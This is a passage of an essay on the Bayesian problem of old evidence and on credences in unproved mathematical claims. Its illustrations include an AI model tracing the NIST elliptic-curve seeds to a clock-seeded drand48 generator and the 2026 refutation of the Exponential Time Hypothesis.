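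The natural extra requirement is a version of conditional proof. If E holds wherever H does in every state of opinion that a thinker could reach, the thinker should be certain that H implies E. Conditionalization can't raise a world's probability once it has fallen to zero. Einstein is certain of E, so he can reach only states of opinion in which E holds wherever H does, and he would have to be certain of X before doing any calculation. Van Fraassen proves that under this requirement X always has the same probability as "either H is false or E is true", which Einstein already knew. The only way he sees to avoid this result is to consider the opinions Einstein might have had if he had never heard of the anomaly, and he doubts that anyone can say what those would be.

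The requirement seems too strong, because being certain that the Danube is longer than the Rhine gives nobody a reason to think that general relativity implies it. Still, van Fraassen's argument establishes that credences alone cannot give X its meaning. Anyone who uses Garber's calculator has to understand derivation independently of it, as Einstein certainly did.

Eells accepts Garber's general plan but thinks it requires the wrong logical knowledge. A user of the calculator must be certain of every tautology built from the sentences in it, however long, but may doubt a triviality such as "everything that is F is F", because the calculator treats that sentence as atomic. Eells would make the requirement depend on how complex a logical fact is. He leaves the measure of complexity to others, and Skipper and Bjerring's limit on the number of inferences is one candidate. His objection is stronger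 against Garber's infinite language than against his treatment of Einstein, which uses only three sentences and so doesn't require anyone to evaluate enormous tautologies.

### Jeffrey's and Earman's conditions

Garber's readers wanted to know when X raises the credence in H, and Richard Jeffrey offered the first answer, also in 1983. Let Z be the sentence "H entails that E is false". Jeffrey assumes the following:

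- E is certain, and the credences in H, X and Z lie strictly between 0 and 1.
- X and Z cannot both be true.
- If H and Z are both true, then E is false.
- P(H | X or Z) is at least as high as P(H), so learning that H has some definite implication about E, whichever it is, does not lower the credence in H.

Since E is certain, H and Z cannot both be true, so all the credence that H has within "X or Z" lies within X. Narrowing "X or Z" to X keeps all of that credence and discards some of the credence that H is false. Therefore P(H | X) is greater than P(H | X or Z), which is at least P(H).

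The last assumption is the weak one. In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014), Jan Sprenger objects that it confuses two virtues of a theory, and Eva and Hartmann quote the passage with approval. Scientists have good reason to pursue theories that make precise predictions, because such theories are easier to test. But a theory that makes more predictions has more ways to be wrong, so making more predictions is hardly a reason to think it true.

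Eells shows how much the assumption excludes. Suppose a physicist has no idea how a calculation will come out, and so gives X and Z equal credence. Then P(H | X or Z) is half of P(H | X) and cannot exceed 0.5, so Jeffrey's theorem cannot apply to anyone whose credence in H is already 0.6. Yet learning X can raise such a credence. Let X and Z have probability 0.2 each, and let H have probability 0.9 if X is true, 0 if Z is true, and 0.7 if neither is. The credence in H is then 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.6. It falls to 0.45 if the physicist learns only that the theory implies something definite (X or Z), and rises to 0.9 if the physicist learns that the theory implies the known fact (X).

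In 1992 John Earman proposed two replacements for Jeffrey's last assumption. The first is that H is more probable given X than if H has no implication about E either way. Since Z would refute H, this comes very close to assuming the conclusion, and Sprenger says it begs the question. The second is that X or Z must be true. Learning X then supports H simply by removing the danger of refutation, but as Earman acknowledged, few scientists can be sure when they first write down a theory that it will settle a particular question.

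Eells doubts that any list of simpler conditions could pick out all and only the cases where X should raise confidence. He takes an example from Jeffrey, in which a theory of acupuncture turns out to imply the true value of the gravitational red shift, the stretching of light as it leaves a gravitational field. That discovery should make people trust the theory less, because a theory of acupuncture that implies a fact about gravity probably contradicts itself and so implies everything. Whether X should raise confidence depends on the content of H and E and on what else the person believes. Eells argues that Bayesians should not expect a general formula here, since they do not expect one for when an ordinary observation supports a hypothesis.

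### The best rival

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, drop strict implication and bring in the competition. They let X mean that H adequately explains E, and Y that the best rival to H does. With E certain, they assume four inequalities:

- P(H | X and not Y) > P(H | not X and not Y)
- P(H | X and not Y) > P(H | not X and Y)
- P(H | X and Y) > P(H | not X and Y)
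- P(H | X and Y) ≥ P(H | not X and not Y)

P(H | X) is a weighted average of the credences in H in the two cases where X is true, and P(H | not X) is a weighted average of those in the two cases where X is false. By the inequalities, every credence in the first average is at least as high as every credence in the second, with at most one pair equal. So if all four cases have positive weight, P(H | X) is higher than P(H | not X). It is therefore also higher than P(H), which lies between them.

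In this illustration, a physicist thinks it most likely that neither theory explains the anomaly:

| H explains E (X) | Rival explains E (Y) | Weight | Credence in H | Weight × credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| yes | yes | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| no | no | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| no | yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.32, the physicist's credence in H. When the physicist finds that H explains the anomaly, only the first two rows remain, and the credence becomes 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. If the rival then fails, the credence rises to 0.6.

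Hartmann and Fitelson meant X to cover explanations that make E probable without entailing it. But William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that an explanatory claim adds no further support for someone who has the relevant statistics. A doctor who knows how common lung cancer is among smokers and among non-smokers can already estimate how likely a patient with the disease is to smoke. Being told that smoking explains the cancer should not change the estimate, so X has no effect and the inequalities cannot all hold. If the doctor does not have the statistics, learning them is a new observation, and the case is not one of old evidence alone. This is a fair limit on what the word "explains" can contribute, but it depends on the doctor having already worked out what the statistics imply. Someone who has the figures but has not done the arithmetic can still learn from doing it.

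Eva and Hartmann found that the inequalities permit a case in which a person becomes less confident in H on learning that H explains E and the rival does not. For example, if the table's rows stay in the same order but have weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 and credences in H of 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, all four inequalities hold. Learning X then raises the credence in H from 0.71 to about 0.84, but learning next that the rival does not explain E lowers it to 0.4. That drop is absurd if Y really means that a competitor explains the evidence.

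Eva and Hartmann repair the conditions by turning the last inequality into an equation, so that H is equally probable whether both theories explain E or neither does. H then has its highest probability when it alone explains E, and the absurd case cannot occur. The numbers in the table already satisfy the equation. But Eva and Hartmann do not think it always holds. If every serious rival has long explained a fact, discovering that H explains it too may not make H more probable, but the repaired conditions guarantee that it does.

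They therefore prefer a simpler model with a single sentence, A: "H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E." Their one assumption is that H is more probable if A is true than if it is false. A scientist need never become certain of A, so the new credence in H is a mixture:

new P(H) = P(H | A) × new P(A) + P(H | not A) × new P(not A)

Jeffrey introduced this form of updating for uncertain evidence. As A becomes more probable, so does H. In Mercury's case, Le Verrier had postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, and Hugo von Seeliger a ring of matter around the Sun. Eva and Hartmann judge that neither was a serious competitor by 1915, which is why Einstein's derivation impressed people so much. The same derivation would have supported his theory far less if there had been a good rival explanation.

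The history supports this emphasis on rivals, but the model's simplicity has drawbacks. "H is more probable if A is true than if it is false" is mathematically equivalent to "learning A raises the credence in H", so Sprenger's complaint about Earman applies here as well. The model also leaves out some detail. In the table, learning X raises the probability of A from 0.2 to two thirds, and the formula then gives H a credence of about 0.48 instead of 0.5. This is because the formula keeps P(H | not A) at its old value of 0.25. Once X is learned, A can be false only if both theories explain E, and in that case H has a credence of 0.3.

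### Imagining that the fact was unknown

In the 1980s, Colin Howson had proposed a different way to measure the support that E gives H, which was to remove E from a person's background knowledge and ask how much learning E would then raise their credence in H. Eells replied that this question often has no definite answer. Without E, perhaps nobody would have thought of H, and in some cases the person might not have survived without knowing E.

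Sprenger combines the counterfactual idea with Garber's X. He imagines a scientist who understands the theories well and knows how they bear on data, but who reasons imperfectly and does not know all the observations, including E. Sprenger assumes that this scientist is certain of E if H and X are both true. If H is false, whether H implies E does not affect how probable E is. A third assumption limits how probable E can be if H is true but does not imply E. When X and H are unrelated, it requires only that E is less than certain in that case. From these assumptions, Sprenger proves that the scientist's credence in H is higher given both E and X than given E alone.

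Suppose the imagined scientist has a credence of 0.2 in H and 0.1 in X, and considers them independent. E has probability 1 if H and X are both true, and 0.1 otherwise. Given E alone, the credence in H is 0.038/0.118, or about 0.32. Given E and X, it is 0.02/0.028, or about 0.71. Learning X alone would leave the credence in H at 0.2, but if X is true, H guarantees E, which would otherwise be surprising. Garber's calculator misses this because once E is certain, it cannot represent how surprising E used to be.

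Eva and Hartmann reply that the technical assumption can fail when X is less likely if H is true. For example, a person may be almost sure that it is sunny outside and also sure that their sitting at a desk has nothing to do with it. They add that experts with the same training disagree about how probable the data make a theory, as cosmologists do over dark matter, so it is unclear whose credences the imagined scientist has. A more practical problem is that imagining physics in 1915 without Mercury's anomaly requires deciding which later measurements, calculations and theories physicists would also have lacked.

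It is also doubtful that Sprenger's result applies to Einstein. Garber had already pointed out that Einstein knew about Mercury the whole time his confidence was rising, and that a claim about someone else's confidence does not explain this rise. The result would apply to Einstein if his actual credences were those that Sprenger's scientist would have after learning E. Sprenger's inequality would then reduce to P(H | X) > P(H), which is what Garber wanted. But Einstein did not acquire his credences in that order, since he knew about the anomaly before he had the theory.

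Howson later gave up his counterfactual proposal. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach in Garber's style can solve the problem and that a classical Bayesian solution, along lines suggested by Roger Rosenkrantz, was available from the start. Eva and Hartmann describe the setting of this solution as objective Bayesianism, on which probabilities measure what the evidence supports rather than what anyone believes. Such a view can answer the static problem, since the support that Mercury's orbit gives relativity need not depend on who already knows about the orbit. Garber conceded in 1983 that Rudolf Carnap's theory of logical probability, a related view, can also answer the static problem. But he observed that Carnap's perfect learning machine does not help with the dynamic problem, because it would never have anything to discover about its own hypotheses.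 Howson's proposal keeps the classical axioms, so it appears to have the same limit.

### The seeds of the American elliptic curves

In October 2026 a language model made a discovery of the kind Garber described, and in this case the probabilities can be estimated. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a set of elliptic curves, equations on which many digital signatures depend. Each curve comes with a "seed", a string of 20 bytes. A public procedure scrambles the seed with a hash function and uses the output to set part of the equation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds, which NIST published in 2000 without explaining where they came from.

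The scrambling prevents anyone from choosing a curve first and working back to its seed, but someone could still try one seed after another until a curve turned up with a weakness that only they knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that the suspicion had some basis, since the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The usual, more innocent story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the wording. Nobody had found the sentence when Valsorda announced a bounty for it in 2023.

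An internal Claude model found a different origin for the seeds, which Valsorda (2026) describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Someone started drand48, a standard random number generator, from the computer's clock and drew 20 bytes at a time, rejecting each string that did not give a valid curve. The clock readings fall in 1997 and 1998, which fits the story that Solinas made the seeds in 1997.

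In Garber's terms, E is the list of seeds, which has been public since 2000. H is the hypothesis that whoever made the seeds drew them from drand48, started from the clock. X is the mathematical fact that drand48, started from certain clock readings of the late 1990s, yields those seeds. H does not entail E, because it doesn't specify the clock reading, so Hartmann and Fitelson's "accounts for" fits better than "entails". H also supports the further claim that there is no backdoor.

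Garber's condition for a rise in confidence is that X be more probable if H is true than if H is false. A match for some clock reading in the right period is almost guaranteed if H is true, but would be a coincidence if H is false. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if each second's starting value could supply ten thousand candidate seeds, there would be fewer than 10¹² candidates among the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible strings of 20 bytes. A given seed from another source would therefore have less than a one in 10³⁶ chance of matching a candidate. The likelihood ratio is so large that the starting credence in H hardly matters.

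The same estimate resolves a worry about hypotheses built to fit a known fact. Garber points out that if a person designs H to account for E and knows from the start that it does, this should not raise their confidence later, because their initial credence in H already reflects it. Eells agrees that E itself does not support such a theory, but he allows that the theory's ability to explain E may give it some support. Anyone looking for the origin of the seeds is searching for a hypothesis that fits, but even if they had tried a million different generators, the chance of an accidental match would still be below one in 10³⁰. The successful hypothesis has almost nothing to adjust apart from the clock reading, so a designer could not have made it fit 160 bits by adjusting it.

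Eva and Hartmann's point about rivals applies too. The deliberate-backdoor theory fits almost any seeds and predicts none in particular, and no one had produced a sentence to support the joke-sentence theory. After the computation, H was the only available hypothesis that yielded the actual strings.

H does not completely rule out a backdoor. An agency could have tried successive clock readings until it found a weak curve, but it would have had fewer than 10¹² candidates to search, so the weakness would have to affect at least about one curve in 10¹². Valsorda also reports that an unexplained rule or accident skipped about half of the valid candidates, which leaves a little room for choice. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, lists other open questions, including one seed for a different family of curves, and reports Anthropic's judgement that a backdoor is now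 much less plausible. According to Anthropic, most researchers already trusted the curves, so their credence changed only a little, however strong the evidence was.

At least some people had said beforehand how they would respond to such a discovery. The notes to a 2023 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever predicted that once someone found an English sentence that generated the seeds, "nobody serious is going to take the seed provenance concerns seriously anymore". This is a conditional credence about the result of a computation, stated three years before anyone had the result. The sentence turned out not to exist, but a clock reading is also an innocent origin that anyone can check, so it can support the same conclusion.

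All the observations in this case were old: the seeds, the published definition of drand48, and the recollection that placed the work in 1997. Nobody found a memo or a witness in 2026. The match between the generator and the seeds was purely a matter of computation, and the definition of drand48 had settled it before NIST published the seeds. A logically omniscient cryptographer would have thought of the generator and seen the match in 2000. For its readers, however, Anthropic's announcement was a new observation, and they had to consider how likely Anthropic was to be mistaken. Valsorda did not have to rely on the announcement for long, because he wrote and ran his own version of the procedure.

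## Probabilities for statements not yet proved

Valsorda's program ran to the end, and its output settled where the seeds came from. People often have to form an opinion earlier, while a calculation is still running or before anyone knows how to carry it out. The theories described so far offer little help then. Hacking's axioms let the π bettor give each digit any credence, as long as the ten add up to 1, and Garber's calculator accepts whatever credence in X the scientist enters. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) criticizes Hacking's approach because relaxing the axioms until somebody proves an implication leaves open what to believe before then.

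### Beliefs about an unfinished computation

The statistician I. J. Good called credences of this kind "evolving" probabilities in the 1960s and later "dynamic" ones, meaning that they can change through thinking alone. He applied the idea to computer chess. The rules and the position on the board already determine whether White can force a win, so a logically omniscient player would give that claim a credence of 1 or 0. But no program can follow every line of play to the end. Instead, it looks some moves ahead, estimates White's chances in the positions it reaches, and combines the estimates. It might put White's chances at 0.6 after looking two moves ahead and at 0.8 after looking four moves ahead from the same position.

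Good also used these probabilities to decide how long the program should think. It should look further in the middle of an exchange of pieces, where one more move of analysis is likely to change the estimate a lot, and it can stop in a quiet position. Good held that a rational player has to weigh the benefits of calculation against the time and effort it takes, much as Pettigrew does in his account of when reasoning is worth doing.

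A chess program has a usable estimate whenever it stops, but stopping an arbitrary program early generally yields nothing, as the computer scientist Boaz Barak observes in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*. Gradient descent is one exception, because it improves a rough answer in small steps.

Even when a program has no partial answer, its user can observe that it has not finished. In 1995 Eric Horvitz and Adrian Klein used this observation to update belief in a theorem while an automated prover was still working on it. Suppose a prover looks for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, and its owner has kept a record of past runs on similar statements. It proved 50 per cent of the true statements within an hour and 70 per cent within ten hours, and refuted 80 per cent of the false ones within an hour and 95 per cent within ten.

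The owner starts the prover on a new statement with a credence of 0.5 that it is true. After an hour, there is no result. Because 50 per cent of true statements are still unsettled at that point, but only 20 per cent of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the credence rises to 0.71. If there is still no result after ten hours, the ratio is 0.3/0.05 = 6 and the credence is 0.86.

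Now suppose that the prover looks only for proofs, not disproofs. It still proves half of the true statements within an hour, but it never settles a false one. Getting no result after an hour is therefore half as likely if the statement is true as if it is false (a ratio of 0.5/1), so it now lowers the owner's credence in the statement.

| Time without a result | Credence if the prover seeks proofs and counterexamples | Credence if it seeks only proofs |
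|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 hour | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 10 hours | 0.86 | 0.23 |

Horvitz and Klein then weighed the value of letting the prover continue against the disadvantage of delaying a decision. Their method is ordinary conditionalization and needs only a starting credence between 0 and 1. Its weakness is that it relies on the record of past runs, which is a good guide if the new statement resembles the old ones. But a famous open problem may not resemble anything the prover has settled before.

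### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a single standard that covers every mathematical statement. They describe a reasoner that has a credence in each sentence of a formal language and revises its credences daily. A slow process, such as a program that works through all possible proofs in order, gives it a growing list of theorems. The reasoner must reach sensible credences in sentences long before they appear on the list.

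The credences serve as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling shares that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far leave open, much as Hacking considers only what a thinker has not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. The credences satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits the market.

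Garrabrant and colleagues present this criterion as a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. Unlike Hacking, who restricted what the opponent may know, they restrict how much it can compute. They prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. Each day the program simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing.

The digits of π show how the criterion constrains credences. Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 15 cents as n grows. A trader could sell a few shares at a time, waiting for the earlier ones to pay out before selling more. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader receives 15 cents a share and pays out 10 on average, so it can keep gaining an average of 5 cents a share forever. The price therefore can't stay at 15 cents, nor at 5 cents, because then a trader could profit by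 buying. If no efficient method predicts the digits, the price must approach 10 cents, which is what Savage's bettor would pay. If an efficient method exists, some trader uses it, and the prices must come to match its predictions.

Similar arguments yield many other results. When two claims about a program's output exclude each other, a trader can profit by selling both whenever their prices add up to more than a dollar, so the reasoner learns to keep its credences in them from adding up to more than 1 before it has run the program. In the limit, its credences obey the ordinary probability axioms, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. It also learns to trust its later beliefs. Its credence in a claim, conditional on its later credence in that claim being above 0.8, is about 0.8 or more.

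These results concern the long run, and the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. Garrabrant and his co-authors also acknowledge that their program uses resources inefficiently and that they have only poor bounds on how quickly its credences improve.

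Many of the results also apply to infinite families of similar claims, such as claims about the digits of π. For a single conjecture, the criterion constrains only the credence's eventual value. *Logical Induction* opens with one such conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2. Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes made it tempting to raise one's credence in this conjecture. The paper asks how large the increase should be, but its theory does not supply a figure.

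### Evidence that falls short of proof

Mathematicians nevertheless often form such opinions. The best-known case in computer science is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most researchers think they differ. *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (Barak, 2012) warns that dismissing all evidence short of proof would only slow the search for the truth. Barak agrees with Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, that in any other science P ≠ NP would by now be considered a law of nature.

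The philosopher Gottlob Frege thought induction was poorly suited to numbers because each number has its own properties, so they lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. Kurt Gödel gave an example in which checking cases does work. The claim is that for every n above 1, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not a zero. Suppose someone has checked this up to n = 10. If the digits behave like random draws, a failure at n = 11 would need about 110 zeros in a row, which has a probability of around one in 10¹¹⁰, and later failures are even less likely. The small cases support the general claim because there is a good model of the unchecked digits.

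Most conjectures come with no such model. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) had none, and its refutation in October 2026 lets us compare what researchers believed with the truth.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition has the form "a or b or c", where a, b and c are each a variable or its negation. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of truth values meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The fastest known method in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*.

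Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It states that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If it is true, better algorithms could lower the record base from 1.307, but not below some limit above 1. A stronger version, SETH, covers conditions with more than three parts and states that, as the conditions get longer, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

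On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of n × log log n/√(log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. As n grows, this exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c, however small. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too. OpenAI supplied a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes both. Anthropic later released its own paper on the refutation.

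### What researchers had believed

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note on why he had believed ETH, after it was refuted. He had written the note about two years earlier and did not change it. In it he called the hypothesis widely believed and gave two reasons for believing it. The first was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he thought worth noting but did not count as mathematical evidence. The second was his own opinion. He regretted that ETH had nothing like the Cook–Levin theorem, which shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. He found that theorem a more persuasive reason to believe P ≠ NP than the failed attempts.

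Others were more cautious, especially about SETH. *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, a talk abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study, reported no consensus on whether either hypothesis was true. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions as strong as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Impagliazzo used to stress that he and his colleagues had deliberately chosen "hypothesis" over "conjecture".

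The best-known dissenter was Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT. In his talk slides, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he declared SETH false, called this the minority opinion, and said the chances of anyone proving him wrong in his lifetime were nil. In an interview for Peterman's *MIT Complexity Theorist*, he explained that related problems had algorithms much faster than exhaustive search, and he saw no reason why satisfiability should be special. One of these problems is Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. But he also said that the truth of SETH was almost irrelevant to him, and that believing it false was useful "operationally" because his failed attempts to refute it kept giving him ideas for other theorems. A researcher can benefit from a working assumption while thinking it more likely wrong than right, so holding one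 is not the same as having a high credence in it.

Numerical estimates were rarer than opinions. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) says there was little data on the odds for problems other than P versus NP, and reports that Williams, in a 2018 article on estimated likelihoods, gave P ≠ NP a likelihood of only 80 per cent. According to a quotation in a Stack Exchange reply, Williams warned in the article that the figures were not rigorous and that their relative sizes mattered more. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow called the remaining 20 per cent for P = NP "nearly 20% too high".

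These figures also limit how confident each man could coherently be in ETH. If P equalled NP, 3-SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm and ETH would be false. ETH therefore implies P ≠ NP, and both men knew this, so neither could have a higher credence in ETH than in P ≠ NP. Williams's credence in ETH could be at most 0.8, while Fortnow's could be close to 1.

### Why the evidence was weaker than it looked

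As with the prover, the main evidence for ETH was a failed search. Researchers had looked for a faster algorithm for decades without finding one. How much this should have counted depends on how likely they were to find such an algorithm if it existed. For someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in ETH and put that chance at 80 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, and the credence rises to 0.83. If the chance was 10 per cent, the ratio is 1/0.9, and the credence rises only to 0.53.

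There were signs that the search had been narrow. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, note that all the known approaches to satisfiability (backtracking, local search and the polynomial method) run into the same limit as the conditions get longer. This limit may equally come from the methods or from the problem, although some researchers had inferred that it came from the problem and proposed a hypothesis even stronger than SETH. Failed attempts that rely on the same few ideas are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures.

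Every case checked makes Gödel's claim about π more probable, but experience with formulas of practical size had no bearing on whether ETH was true. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an instance must be before the new algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. For the version with the best bound, the instance must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Even if Impagliazzo and Paturi had been given this algorithm in 1999, no test on any computer could have distinguished it from exhaustive search.

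ETH also seems to get some of its credibility from P ≠ NP. Every problem in NP translates to each of the thousands of NP-complete problems, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of NP. *why believe that pnp is impossible* (2009) described the failure of people with very different backgrounds to find such an algorithm as strong evidence for P ≠ NP. Aaronson makes a similar point in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. A single link between the easy problems and the NP-complete ones would prove that P = NP, and nobody has found one in half a century of work.

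Much of this evidence does not apply to ETH. A translation that makes an instance much larger is harmless when the question is about polynomial time, but it can cancel the gain from a slightly faster algorithm. A faster algorithm for some NP-complete problem would therefore have refuted ETH only if 3-SAT translated into that problem with little growth in size. Fortnow notes that the refutation likewise gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

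Williams also found SETH attractive because it gave researchers a "convenient worldview". If it were true, many textbook algorithms would be the best possible, including the standard one for edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of text into another. An assumption's usefulness is a good reason to study it, but it is evidence that the assumption is true only if false assumptions would be less useful. According to the Institute for Advanced Study abstract, the hypotheses would also have many consequences if they were false, and either answer would give a unified picture of many NP-complete problems, which suggests that false assumptions would not be less useful here.

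The last consideration was the history of the field. Emanuele Viola had argued that complexity theorists had been wrong before and might be wrong about P ≠ NP. Fortnow replied in 2018 that this picked a few surprises out of a great many theorems that went the expected way, which was like expecting to win a lottery because other people have won. He added that there had been no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s. His argument from past frequencies was reasonable, but those frequencies came from theorems that people had been able to prove, so they were a poor guide to what a much more powerful searcher would find.

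### How far to correct

Other such assumptions failed along with ETH that autumn. Anthropic found an algorithm that runs in about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had widely believed that no exponent below 2 was possible. Anthropic also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. The Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, turned out to be true. Gasarch scored himself one out of four.

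Suppose he had given each of the four a probability of 0.9 and treated them as independent. The probability that at least three would fail is then 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 270. Either 0.9 would have been too high or the four were far from independent. Dependence is plausible whatever the right probability was, because the case for each rested largely on the same fact, that nobody had found a better algorithm.

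False hardness assumptions are likely to be settled sooner than true ones. As Fortnow observed in 2018, a single algorithm is enough to refute a claim of hardness, while a proof of hardness has to cover every possible algorithm. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI's AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems given to it in its first large release of results that October. The solved problems are not a random sample, so it would be a mistake to conclude that three quarters of the remaining hardness assumptions are false.

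Informal evidence has also led to correct guesses. After OpenAI showed that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps, Gasarch thought 2.25 "pretty enough" to be the best possible exponent, unlike the previous record of 2.37117. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he recalls planning to believe this if perhaps 23 or 35 days passed without an improvement. OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, an outcome he had never considered. His waiting period was half a joke, but the reasoning behind it is sound. If a searcher often succeeds, a month without an improvement can be stronger evidence than decades of failure by one that rarely does.

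The refutation of ETH should also change credences in P ≠ NP. Since ETH implies P ≠ NP, the laws of probability fix the new credence for anyone who learns only that ETH is false:

P(P ≠ NP | ETH is false) = (P(P ≠ NP) − P(ETH)) / (1 − P(ETH))

A researcher with credences of 0.99 in P ≠ NP and 0.9 in ETH should lower the first to 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 on learning that ETH is false. If the credence in ETH had been 0.98, the credence in P ≠ NP should fall to 0.5. Few complexity theorists would accept the second result, which suggests that a credence of 0.98 in ETH would have been careless, formed without asking what else would have to be true if ETH were false.

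However, researchers learned more than that ETH is false. The new algorithm is only barely faster than exponential time, and Fortnow points out that it comes nowhere near what a subexponential algorithm for all of NP would require. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both facts fit well with P ≠ NP, so confidence in it should fall less than the formula implies.

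## Deductions that may contain mistakes

The formula for revising P ≠ NP takes it as certain that ETH is false. That is reasonable because a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, has confirmed a refutation. Most deductions never get such a check. Hacking still treats a thinker as knowing the result of a finished calculation, and Garber treats Einstein as becoming certain that his equations imply the advance of Mercury's perihelion. But a bettor who works out a remote digit of π by hand learns only that a calculation that seemed correct gave a 7. Similarly, a model that finishes a long chain of thought has evidence only that reasoning that seemed correct led to its conclusion.

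### How small error rates add up

Suppose a derivation has 200 steps, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that every step is right is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. If each step has a 99 per cent chance, the chance of a fully correct derivation drops to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

Neither figure is the probability that the conclusion is true, partly because reasoners catch some of their mistakes, as GPT-4 did when it took back its denial about 60 per cent of 700. If a reasoner errs in one step in a hundred but corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of a derivation with no remaining mistakes goes back up from 13 to 82 per cent.

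Mistakes also cluster. A reasoner that gets 99 per cent of steps right makes two mistakes on average in a 200-step derivation. Suppose instead that it misreads one question in ten, makes twenty mistakes on each of those, and makes none on the rest. The average is the same, but 90 per cent of its derivations are flawless.

Finally, a faulty derivation can end in a true conclusion, because the bad step was unnecessary, a second mistake cancelled the first, or the reasoner was lucky. If the premises are true, then

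P(conclusion true) = P(no mistake) + P(mistake) × P(conclusion true | mistake)

If a derivation has a 13 per cent chance of containing no mistake, and half of all faulty derivations end in a true conclusion, then its conclusion has a 57 per cent chance of being true. This estimate does not take into account the content of the conclusion, which is also evidence about whether the steps are correct. For example, a derivation that ends in 1 = 2 certainly contains a mistake, however reliable its author.

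Success on single steps is also a poor guide to success on whole proofs. *ProofGap* (2026), a test of formal reasoning, gives models single steps from written solutions and the full exercises those steps came from. With eight attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both proved 87.9 per cent of the steps, but only 21.4 and 13.9 per cent of the exercises respectively. If only independent steps mattered, the two models should have done equally well on the exercises. A full proof also requires choosing the right lemmas, checking side conditions and fitting the parts together.

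### Hume's regress

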